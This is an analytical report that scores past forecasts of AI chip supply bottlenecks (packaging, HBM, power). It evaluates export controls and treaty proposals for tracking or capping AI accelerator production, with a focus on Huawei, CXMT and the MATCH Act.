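| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
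| July 2023 | Patel and colleagues | Packaging and HBM limit accelerators, and wafers don't | Packaging and then HBM were tightest through 2025 | Right |
| July 2023 | Patel and colleagues | Micron is unlikely to ship leading-edge HBM in early 2024 | Micron announced volume production in February 2024 | Wrong |
| July 2023 | TSMC | CoWoS capacity doubles in 2024 | Average capacity rose about 2.1-fold | Right |
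| July 2023 | TSMC | The packaging shortage eases around the end of 2024 | Packaging was at its tightest then, and eased somewhat from spring 2025 | Early |
| July 2023 | TSMC | AI processors go from 6% of revenue to the low teens in five years | Mid-teens in 2024 | Late |
| July 2024 | TSMC | CoWoS capacity more than doubles in 2025 | Average capacity rose about 2.1-fold | Right |
| July 2024 | TSMC | The packaging shortage eases in 2026 | Packaging still limited customers' growth in July 2026 | Early |
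| August 2024 | Epoch AI | The United States has about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in 2030 | It probably passed 30 gigawatts in 2026 | Late |
| August 2024 | Epoch AI | By 2030, power limits the largest training runs before chips do | Not yet due | Open |
| September 2024 | Morgan Stanley | HBM supply exceeds demand in 2025 | The four big designers alone used about 90% of it, and 97% by the end of the year | Wrong |
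| Early 2025 | TSMC | AI accelerator revenue grows by a mid-40s percentage a year to 2029 | TSMC raised this to the mid-to-high 50s in January 2026 | Late |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | TSMC has 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2026 | Later estimates are 120,000 to 140,000 | Late |

### TSMC built what it promised and still ran short

TSMC was good at predicting how much packaging capacity it would add over the next year. The midpoints of the year-end estimates that Epoch AI uses are 14,500 wafers a month for 2023, 37,500 for 2024 and 70,000 for 2025. That makes the average about 26,000 during 2024 and 54,000 during 2025. For 2023 the average was probably around 12,500. So capacity doubled twice, as promised, and grew more than fourfold in two years. (Measured from one year-end to the next, it grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, and the first forecast looks too low.)

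In early 2025, Jensen Huang said that packaging capacity had quadrupled in under two years but was still a bottleneck for Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*.

Wei pushed back his date for the end of the shortage by at least a year between mid-2023 and mid-2024. In July 2023, he expected some relief in about 17 months. A year later, an analyst reminded him that he had recently hoped for balance by the end of 2024. Wei answered that supply would stay very tight through 2025 and that he hoped it would ease in 2026, at least another 17 months away.

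Epoch AI estimates that the packaging shortage eased slightly after the first quarter of 2025. If that is the easing Wei predicted in 2023, he was only a few months early. But the newer form of packaging that Blackwell needs stayed scarce, and in October 2025 Wei described capacity for both wafers and packaging as "very tight".

TSMC had little reason in 2023 to expect a boom on this scale. Its then chairman, Mark Liu, said on the July earnings call that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" about AI to the long term. TSMC's planners assumed that AI processors would make up a certain share of data-centre processors, but he admitted that they had not yet checked this model against real data. Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* records an analyst asking whether TSMC might have too much packaging capacity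 after 2024.

### The HBM surplus that didn't arrive

In September 2024 Morgan Stanley published a note called "Winter Looms". The bank expected HBM supply to more than double in 2025 and to overtake demand, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix shares nosedive after Morgan Stanley downgrade*. It downgraded SK Hynix by two notches and cut its target share price from 260,000 won to 120,000. Bloomberg's *SK Hynix Shares Tumble on Double Downgrade at Morgan Stanley* (2024) reported that the shares fell by as much as 11%.

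The English versions of the volumes behind this forecast seem to contain a mistake. TrendForce (2024) relayed a supply of 250 billion gigabits and a demand of 150 billion, both for 2024, but the whole industry will probably ship only about 38 billion gigabits in 2026. Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so "250" of those units is 25 billion, and somebody probably added a zero in translation. The year looks wrong too, since other reports of the note say 2025. With both corrections, the supply figure is close to the bank Nomura's estimate for 2025, which Longport's *Winter is coming?* gives as 2.8 to 3 billion gigabytes, or 22 to 24 billion gigabits.

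Morgan Stanley apparently expected 25 billion gigabits of HBM supply and 15 billion of demand. We can roughly check this against the 2025 HBM market, which was worth $35 billion. If we assume an average price of $10 to $15 a gigabyte, buyers took 19 to 28 billion gigabits. The supply forecast was therefore about right, and the demand forecast was too low by a quarter or more.

Many analysts disagreed with the note at the time. Shim and Bae (2024), in *Analysts rebut Morgan Stanley's chip winter view; oversupply unlikely*, quoted several who thought a surplus was unlikely soon. KED Global also reported an objection that deserved more attention, which was that Morgan Stanley was recommending Nvidia and TSMC because of AI demand while predicting a surplus of the memory that goes into the same chips. These views don't quite contradict each other, because Samsung's expansion could have exceeded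 even strong demand. Still, a forecast of a surplus in one component should be consistent with the forecaster's view of the components used with it.

After SK Hynix reported record results in October, Morgan Stanley admitted that its short-term view of the shares had been wrong but still said the memory cycle had peaked, according to Asia Business Daily's *"SK Hynix Halved" Morgan Stanley Admits "We Were Wrong" After Surprise Earnings*. Its view of the cycle was also wrong. Ordinary DRAM prices weakened for a few months around the start of 2025, but by mid-2026 Micron's gross margin had more than doubled.

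### Electricity as the next limit

Several executives said in 2024 that electricity would run short next. In February Elon Musk predicted that by 2025 companies wouldn't find enough electricity to run all their chips. In April Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the GPU shortage was easing and that energy would limit companies before money did.

By the rules above, Musk's forecast was early. Nadella had this problem at Microsoft in late 2025, but memory and packaging were still limiting the industry as a whole. Zuckerberg gave no firm date, but he was too optimistic about chips, since packaging was at its tightest several months after he spoke.

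Epoch AI's August 2024 study is a more careful version of the same view. Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be in 2030, measured in FLOP (the number of calculations). Available power would allow between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and chip manufacturing between 1 × 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰. These ranges mostly overlap, so the ranking of power as a tighter limit than chips was uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess was that one company could gather 8 gigawatts for a training run, more than the roughly 6 that a run on the existing trend would need.

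The study also underestimated how quickly the United States would power AI data centres. It projected growth from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, or 47% a year, which implies about 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. All the accelerators sold by then needed roughly 25 gigawatts worldwide, excluding cooling. If half to 70% of them were in the United States, they needed 12 to 17 gigawatts there, about twice the study's implied figure or more. Adding the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected for 2026 takes the total past the 30 gigawatts the study projected for 2030.

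Epoch AI called its projection conservative. It based the projection largely on utilities' growth plans and assumed that AI would get only the power other data centres left over. The forecasting error weakens the case for power as the first limit but doesn't settle the question, because demand for power also grew faster than expected. In April 2025 Epoch AI still thought companies would probably get the chips and money they needed by 2030 but might run short of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

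### Naming the limit and dating its end

Forecasters were better at identifying the bottleneck than at predicting when it would end, but this comparison overstates their foresight. Patel and colleagues were mostly describing conditions in July 2023, when unpackaged dies were already piling up at TSMC. They deserve more credit for listing HBM as scarce well over a year before it became the tightest constraint.

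No forecaster in the table predicted the shortage of leading-edge wafers. In July 2023 Wei said TSMC had no problem supplying them, which was correct at the time, but 27 months later he said wafer capacity was very tight. So a component can go from having nearly a third of its capacity idle to being a candidate for the bottleneck in little more than two years.

A useful benchmark is to predict the same bottleneck as the year before. That method would have predicted packaging for 2024, which was right, and packaging for 2025, which was wrong after the first quarter. For 2026 it would have predicted memory, which is still in dispute. It's hard to show that any of the experts did better than this method.

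### Whether supply or demand caused the errors

Over one year, forecasters erred mainly on demand. TSMC's capacity forecasts were right, and Morgan Stanley's supply figure was roughly right. Deloitte's forecast of 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2025, cited in longyield's *TSMC at the Center of the AI Boom*, was also accurate.

Supply forecasts over longer periods were also poor, because suppliers changed their plans when demand surprised them. In 2024 TSMC spoke of expanding CoWoS capacity by 60% a year, but Wei had dropped the figure by July. Growth at that rate from the end of 2023 would give about 59,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, less than half of the latest estimates.

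TSMC underestimated how quickly its own spending would grow. In October 2025 its finance chief said that the budget of a company that size was unlikely to jump in any single year. By July 2026 TSMC had raised its 2026 budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 50% more than the 2025 budget of $40 billion to $42 billion. Around the end of 2025 the analyst Ben Bajarin told Tom's Hardware that "nobody's scaling up" wafer or substrate capacity, but TSMC's new budget soon made that out of date.

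In the same article, TrendForce projected 120,000 to 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026. Later estimates match this projection, but TrendForce made some of them, so the match isn't an independent check.

### Forecasters' incentives

TSMC loses money if it builds factories that nobody needs, and it may lose customers if they think a shortage will last. It therefore has reasons to forecast modest demand and an early end to shortages, and all four of its wrong forecasts erred in that direction.

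Memory makers benefit when people expect a long shortage, but their forecasts can still be useful. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that HBM would stay scarce through 2027, and it was right for the first year. Micron was bolder in 2023, when it aimed for a larger share of the HBM market than of the DRAM market. In 2026 its HBM share still looked slightly smaller than its DRAM share.

Forecasts from firms that sell analysis show no common bias. DIGITIMES's forecast for packaging was too low, while Patel and colleagues were right about scarcity but too sceptical about Micron. These firms profit from attention to the supply chain whether supply tightens or loosens. They also reserve much of their detail for subscribers, which makes their forecasts harder to score.

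Banks disagreed about whether there would be an HBM surplus. Morgan Stanley and BNP Paribas both worried about one, according to the Asia Business Daily headline *Morgan Stanley and BNP Paribas Agree "Concerns Over HBM 'Oversupply'"*, while Nomura expected buyers to buy all the supply. Morgan Stanley had also reversed its opinion of SK Hynix within three months.

TSMC and Morgan Stanley had different interests, yet both underestimated how much AI hardware people would buy, so incentives explain less of the error than they seem to. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told Tom's Hardware that chip executives' actual visibility into demand is "precisely zero", partly because customers order twice when supplies are short.

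### What eleven scored forecasts can prove

Even if these forecasts were independent and picked at random, three successes out of eleven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 6% to 61%.

Five of these forecasts date from the same month and six come from one company, mainly because TSMC publishes transcripts. Most of the misses happened because the AI boom was larger than expected, so they are closer to one observation than to seven. If cloud companies had cut their budgets in early 2025, "Winter Looms" might now be famous for being right, and TSMC's dates for the end of the packaging shortage might look too late.

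People also remember forecasts that moved share prices or failed badly, while forecasts of another tight year are harder to find. So the true success rate could well be higher than the table shows, particularly for forecasts of a year or less.

### How wide a range for 2028 to 2030

The two longer packaging forecasts give a rough idea of how errors grow. DIGITIMES's forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.5 after 18 months, and the forecast based on TSMC's 60% growth rate was too low by a factor of about 2.2 after two and a half years. In both cases, the error grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 per year.

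At that rate, a forecast made at the end of 2026 could be off by a factor of 1.7 for the end of 2028 and nearly 3 for the end of 2030. Both past errors were underestimates, but the record covers only a boom. Memory makers' earlier slumps show that forecasts can also be far too high, so the range should extend about as far below the forecast as above it.

Epoch AI's ranges for 2030 were 2 to 45 gigawatts of power for one company's training run, and chips equivalent to between 20 million and 400 million H100s. These ranges were not absurdly cautious, although they looked too wide to be useful when published, because an uncertainty of a factor of 3 in each direction already gives a ninefold range.

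The order in which components run short should be somewhat easier to forecast than the size of each shortage, because a surprise in demand affects all of them at once. But the order would be predictable only if the shortages differed widely. The shortages estimated for 2027 are about 7% for HBM and 1 to 8% for packaging, and DIGITIMES's forecast was off by far more than that in 18 months. A forecast for 2028 should therefore name two or three candidates unless one is at least a third scarcer than the next.

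The middle case above had 175 billion gigabits of HBM demand and 114 billion of supply in 2030. If the demand forecast is off by a factor of 3 either way, demand could be anything from about 60 billion to 500 billion gigabits. The actual mismatch with supply would be smaller than that range implies, because memory makers would build more in the high case and leave cleanrooms empty in the low one.

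## Where controls on AI hardware have leverage

Governments have to write rules for AI hardware without knowing which component will be scarcest when the rules take effect. How much this matters depends on whether they want to keep computing power from a rival, limit the world's total, or find out who has how much.

A government that wants to deny chips to a rival needs to know what limits that rival's output, which may differ from what limits output elsewhere. Packaging was the component in shortest supply worldwide at the start of 2025, but it is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry, according to Epoch AI. Denying Huawei, China's leading accelerator designer, access to TSMC's packaging lines would therefore have done the company little harm.

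To limit the world's supply of AI accelerators, governments need to cap a production stage that every producer has to use, and set the cap low enough to make that stage the binding constraint. Counting accelerators requires a stage that all of them pass through and that inspectors can observe, whether or not it has spare capacity.

A control that serves one aim can work against another. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) that China can't buy goes to someone else. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of HBM as Huawei's, so if memory is the limit everywhere, each gigabyte that moves from Huawei to Nvidia raises the world's total computing power.

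### How deep a cut has to be

Suppose a rival has enough memory for exactly 100,000 accelerators a year, while 30% of its logic capacity is unused. Because the scarcest input sets the total, the same percentage cut has very different effects on the two inputs:

| Size of the cut | Output if the cut is to memory | Output if the cut is to logic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| 30% | 70,000 | 100,000 |
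| 40% | 60,000 | About 86,000 |
| 50% | 50,000 | About 71,000 |

Huawei seems to have had even more spare logic capacity than this. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that its Ascend accelerators needed at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC was due to have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If Ascend had priority for all of it, a control would have to remove more than two-thirds of that capacity before Ascend output fell. The real spare capacity is smaller, because phone makers and other accelerator designers also want those wafers.

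Chip designers can also offset a cut to the input that limits supply by using less of it in each accelerator. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry about 256 gigabytes of HBM in 2028, and says Nvidia has considered as little as 192. If a treaty cut world HBM output by 10% and designers reduced the average accelerator's HBM from 288 gigabytes to 256, the industry could make slightly more accelerators than before, though they would be worse at some kinds of work.

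A halt to sales of EUV machines would limit the world's supply of AI chips only slowly. Chipmakers would keep the 300 or more machines they already have, and making AI chips took only about a quarter of those in 2026.

### What the concentration index measures

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored each stage of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is. It adds up the squares of the firms' market shares:

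index = 10,000 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + ...)

where each *s* is one firm's share, written as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal-sized firms | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 2,030 | 4.9 | Top three have 74% |
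| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 | 57% |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | 90% |
| EUV machines | About 10,000 | 1 | 100% |

The HBM score is consistent with market shares of 57%, 22% and 21%. Two of the three makers are South Korean, so grouping the shares by country would raise the score to about 6,600. The country-level score is more relevant to export controls because they depend on the consent of governments.

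China's HBM industry is even more concentrated. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT makes ten times as much HBM as its rival XMC, which gives a concentration index of about 8,300. A rule that kept CXMT from buying tools would therefore affect about 90% of Chinese HBM.

The index measures how few suppliers a government would have to deal with. A monopolist scores 10,000 even if half its factory is idle, so a high score doesn't mean the product is scarce. The index also doesn't measure how quickly a rival could replace that product.

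Akimitsu also explains why raising an input's price may achieve little. A 1% rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by 1% times the input's share of that cost. EUV machines account for about 2% of the cost of a gigawatt, so a tax that doubled their price would hardly reduce orders for chips. Refusing to sell the machines would eventually stop the expansion of leading-edge production.

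### Which stage to control

#### The stage that binds now

*High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) calls for tighter controls on HBM because China can't make nearly enough of it. Restricting the component in shortest supply gives a small cut the most effect, but the bottleneck may have moved by the time the rule takes effect.

HBM came to limit Huawei's AI chip production largely because of American policy. Until December 2024, Chinese companies could still buy "massive volumes" of it, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. A government planning to cut off a rival's supply of an input should therefore give more weight to whether the input would become the limit after the cutoff, and how long the rival would need to replace it, than to whether it is the limit today.

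#### The most concentrated stage

A control on a near-monopoly needs the cooperation of only one or two companies, and it can stay useful as the bottleneck moves. This argument is strongest when the goal is to count chips. When the goal is to deny chips to a buyer, following it can mean controlling the wrong stage of production, as controlling TSMC's packaging lines would have been for Huawei.

#### Manufacturing equipment

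Chipmakers take years to replace their machines, so a control on equipment is less likely to be out of date by the time it takes effect. Dutch and American rules already keep EUV machines out of China. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and industry insiders put the resulting yield at about 40%, half the usual figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

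The MATCH Act, a bipartisan American bill introduced in April 2026, would extend the controls to most remaining DUV machines and end servicing of those already in China. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reported that FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers DUV machines the easiest part of China's AI supply chain to control. By the calculation above, however, the bill would have to remove a lot of SMIC's capacity before it reduced Ascend output in the next year or two. It might do more damage by constraining CXMT, which uses DUV machines to make memory.

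Some researchers want to go further and control tools that China doesn't yet depend on, such as those for hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly, copper to copper. Huawei plans to use hybrid bonding to stack the logic in its Ascend chips from 2030, but Epoch AI found that American controls don't cover most of the tools. Chinese buyers may already be stocking up. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

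#### Finished accelerators

A regulator can define a finished chip by its measured performance, without tracing thousands of parts. In January 2026 the United States began to consider exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Exporters have to submit the chips for testing in the United States and certify that making them won't divert foundry capacity from American customers (Mayer Brown, 2026).

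In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues for keeping the earlier, stricter limits. He argues that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia, which undermines one reason for loosening them, the fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor.

The decision to let China buy finished chips could outweigh the controls on components. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites researchers who estimated that the new policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make in 2026. Deliveries may have been far lower, since Chinese cloud companies expected very few of the Nvidia chips they had ordered to arrive soon.

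### The HBM controls of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency, announced the rule on 2 December 2024. It covers HBM with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. A stack of HBM4, at about 2,500 gigabytes a second, would need an area of at least 1,250 square millimetres to fall outside the rule. That is bigger than any die a lithography machine can print, so manufacturers have little room to avoid the rule by redesigning HBM.

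The US Commerce Department reviews applications to sell high-bandwidth memory to Chinese companies with a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Only companies from the United States and certain allied countries can use an exception for some memory with bandwidth below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre.

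#### Thirteen million stacks

Officials had signalled for nine months that a rule was coming, and Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung in that time. Most of the rule's provisions then gave companies until 31 December to comply, and Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped another 7 million stacks to China that month, worth about $1.4 billion.

An Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, needs eight memory stacks. The December shipments alone were enough for 875,000 of these chips, or 700,000 if a fifth of the packages failed. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascends in 2025, so it got roughly a year's worth of memory in the four weeks between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date.

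After that, some Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove it. The rule covered separate stacks but not memory already built into a chip. SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has since stopped, according to Grunewald and Akula.

#### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. The table groups them by the memory they use. The last column shows how many Nvidia H100s would match each group's computing speed, based on Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100 equivalents.

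| Memory | Ascends | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | About 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | About 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | About 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | About 40,000 |

On these figures, foreign HBM still provides about 43% of Huawei's new computing power two years after the ban, and Chinese HBM about 14%. The smuggling estimates are speculative, because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

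The top row shows how Huawei worked around the ban. Its Ascend 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei sells it for processing users' prompts, which needs less bandwidth than writing the replies. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says instead that the card built on this chip carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. If so, 750,000 of them would need more than three times as much memory as the 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM. That is hard to reconcile with the same article's statement that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume, so Epoch AI's account is more likely.

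The ban seems to limit Huawei more than the chip count alone suggests. Huawei's total is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, and the stockpile should run out during the year. After that, with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make around a million H100 equivalents in 2028, not much more than in 2026, while Nvidia's output would roughly quadruple.

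#### How soon Chinese HBM could replace the imports

*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, the generation of memory used in Nvidia's B300, although its yield was only 20 to 30%. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%, so, other things being equal, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix for each good stack.

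Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. In February Grunewald and Akula expected 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. That is possible only if they meant whole stacks, because with eight dies to a stack, 7 million dies would supply fewer than 80,000 accelerators. Epoch AI estimates 240,000 Ascends, which use four larger stacks each, or about a million stacks in total.

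Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable HBM by 2028 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of HBM would grow from 2.7 times to about 9, because Huawei can't get chips made with the newest processes. As a result, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could buy at home, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

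The evidence therefore supports the HBM controls more as a way to keep Huawei behind from 2027 than as a way to reduce its output in 2025 and 2026. It also suggests that the HBM and equipment controls reinforce each other. Huawei could use less memory per chip if it had better logic, but the equipment controls make better logic hard to get.

Exports of finished chips weaken both. A million H200s would contain about 141 million gigabytes of HBM, two-thirds as much as the stockpile of 13 million stacks.

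### Whether rules can keep up with the bottleneck

The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to adopt matching restrictions, with a possible 90-day extension (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Act's sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed at the start of December. The table assumes that Congress passes it that month.

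| Rule or bottleneck | Duration |
|---|---|
| HBM controls, from the first signals to compliance | About 10 months |
| MATCH Act, from introduction to the first restrictions | 14 to 17 months |
| Packaging as the world's tightest component | About 6 months around the start of 2025 |
| Memory as the world's tightest component | At least 9 months in 2025, then disputed |
| HBM as Huawei's main limit | At least 2 years, from 2026 |

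If a government restricted whichever component was limiting global chip supply, the bottleneck would often have moved by the time the rule took effect. Had it noticed the packaging shortage in October 2024 and moved as quickly as the United States did on HBM, its rule would have taken effect in August 2025, when memory was already the tighter constraint.

A rival's bottleneck can last longer because the control keeps other suppliers away. The delay before a control takes effect still matters, since it gives the rival time to stockpile. Grunewald and Akula want future rules to come with as little warning as possible, even if that loses some allied support. Less warning would have made a large difference in December 2024, but surprise is hard to achieve when several governments have to change their own laws.

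Stockpiling has already weakened the MATCH Act's ban on new sales. CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC have enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The sales ban might therefore have little effect on them before late 2029. The ban on servicing would affect them sooner. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, yields would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months, or between mid-2028 and early 2029.

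### What controls cost other buyers and allies

The HBM ban somewhat reduces the supply of ordinary memory for phones and PCs, because it gives CXMT a reason to make HBM on wafers it would otherwise use for ordinary memory. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028, equal to about 1.5% and 5% of the world's 2026 DRAM capacity. CXMT would probably have made some HBM anyway, so the ban accounts for only part of this shift.

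The MATCH Act could cost them much more. CXMT's three factories can each make about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned expansion could take its total past 600,000. The extra 300,000 would equal about 15% of world DRAM capacity in 2026, as much as the whole industry might add in a year. If the bill stopped that expansion, phones and PCs would stay expensive for longer. Accelerators might too, because other DRAM makers would have less reason to switch wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Hindustan Times reports that China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and couldn't expand that production without new DUV machines.

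Allied countries lose sales and some control over their trade policy. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in November that his government aimed to stop the bill from passing. China was expected to provide about 20% of ASML's sales in 2026. In 2024, Japanese lobbying for the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China, helped keep CXMT off the Entity List, the main American export blacklist.

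China can retaliate by restricting exports of gallium, a metal used in some chips. It makes about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and Akimitsu gives that market an index of 9,804. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

Controls also guarantee customers for Chinese suppliers. Few buyers would choose memory with a 20 to 30% yield if they could get SK Hynix's. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. China wanted its own chip industry before any of these rules, so we can't attribute all of that growth to the controls. The global memory shortage has probably helped CXMT more than the controls have, since the company made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026 after a loss a year earlier.

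### Proposals to count or cap production

Researchers worried about dangerous AI have proposed treaties that would monitor the chip supply chain or limit what it makes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests starting with HBM production, logic factories, packaging and EUV machines. Chip production could continue under monitoring, but the paper suggests banning all new AI chips if monitoring proved impossible.

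*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Six would track chip production, but only two would cap it, and the same two would control exports of factory equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten want inspectors to follow every new accelerator from the wafer to its installation in a monitored data centre, and to halt any factory they can't track. They think this is technically feasible today because so few companies make the parts.

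Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, but has identified the data centres that hold only 15% of them. Satellites may miss data centres smaller than about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for around 10,000 H100s. *The Closing Window* (2026) also finds that new chips are much easier to track than those already sold.

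Chips made before tracking began, however, will make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing power each year. After two years, their share will be about 9% if the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, or 25% if it only doubles each year. This is a strong argument for starting to track chips early, although even 9% could be enough for a dangerous project.

#### What inspectors would count

HBM is a poor measure of computing power. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips differ 2.7-fold in computing power per unit of HBM, and the gap will probably grow. Inspectors who counted only HBM would also miss half of Huawei's 2026 accelerators, if Epoch AI is right about the 950PR.

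The finished package is a better point of control, because inspectors can see both the logic and the memory. An existing American rule uses a similar test. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* says one criterion is that a package contain no HBM and, for exports in 2027, fewer than 35 billion transistors. The 950PR has about 800 square millimetres of logic. Even at half of SMIC's best transistor density, that would be about 45 billion transistors, so the package would fail on transistor count even if it had no HBM.

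Comparing the parts that enter a packaging plant with the accelerators that leave it would reveal large diversions but could miss small ones. If companies make 26 million accelerators in 2027, as DIGITIMES expects, an unexplained loss of 1% would be 260,000 chips, enough to fill 26 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. Ordinary packaging failures can exceed 1%, so inspectors would need to check the scrap and track individual chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes records of every transfer between companies, backed by inspections and stock audits.

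#### Caps, and who would have to agree

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to check that factories stay below a maximum number of chips. A cap on finished accelerators would be harder to get around than a cap on HBM, since designers couldn't avoid it by using less memory. The cap would have to be set in computing power, or designers would make each accelerator larger.

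*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates monitoring and equipment restrictions as usable now, and full control of production as possible only in the near term. It also warns that export controls lose leverage if the supply chain becomes less concentrated. Packaging is becoming less concentrated, but slowly. DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package 85.8% of high-end accelerators in 2027, and that share alone would give a concentration index of about 7,400. Inspectors could still cover the few other large packagers.

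The political obstacles are greater. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. The Dutch response to the MATCH Act suggests that these problems are serious even between allies, and even for a rule that would not affect most of ASML's business. A global cap would restrict everyone's purchases, and China would have to join because Western suppliers' records don't cover SMIC's wafers or CXMT's memory.

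China's absence from the treaty would matter little while Huawei makes less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, but it would matter much more by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, at least half of what Nvidia was expected to make in 2026. A country could also join the treaty, build up its chip industry and then leave, a risk that *An International Agreement* raises.
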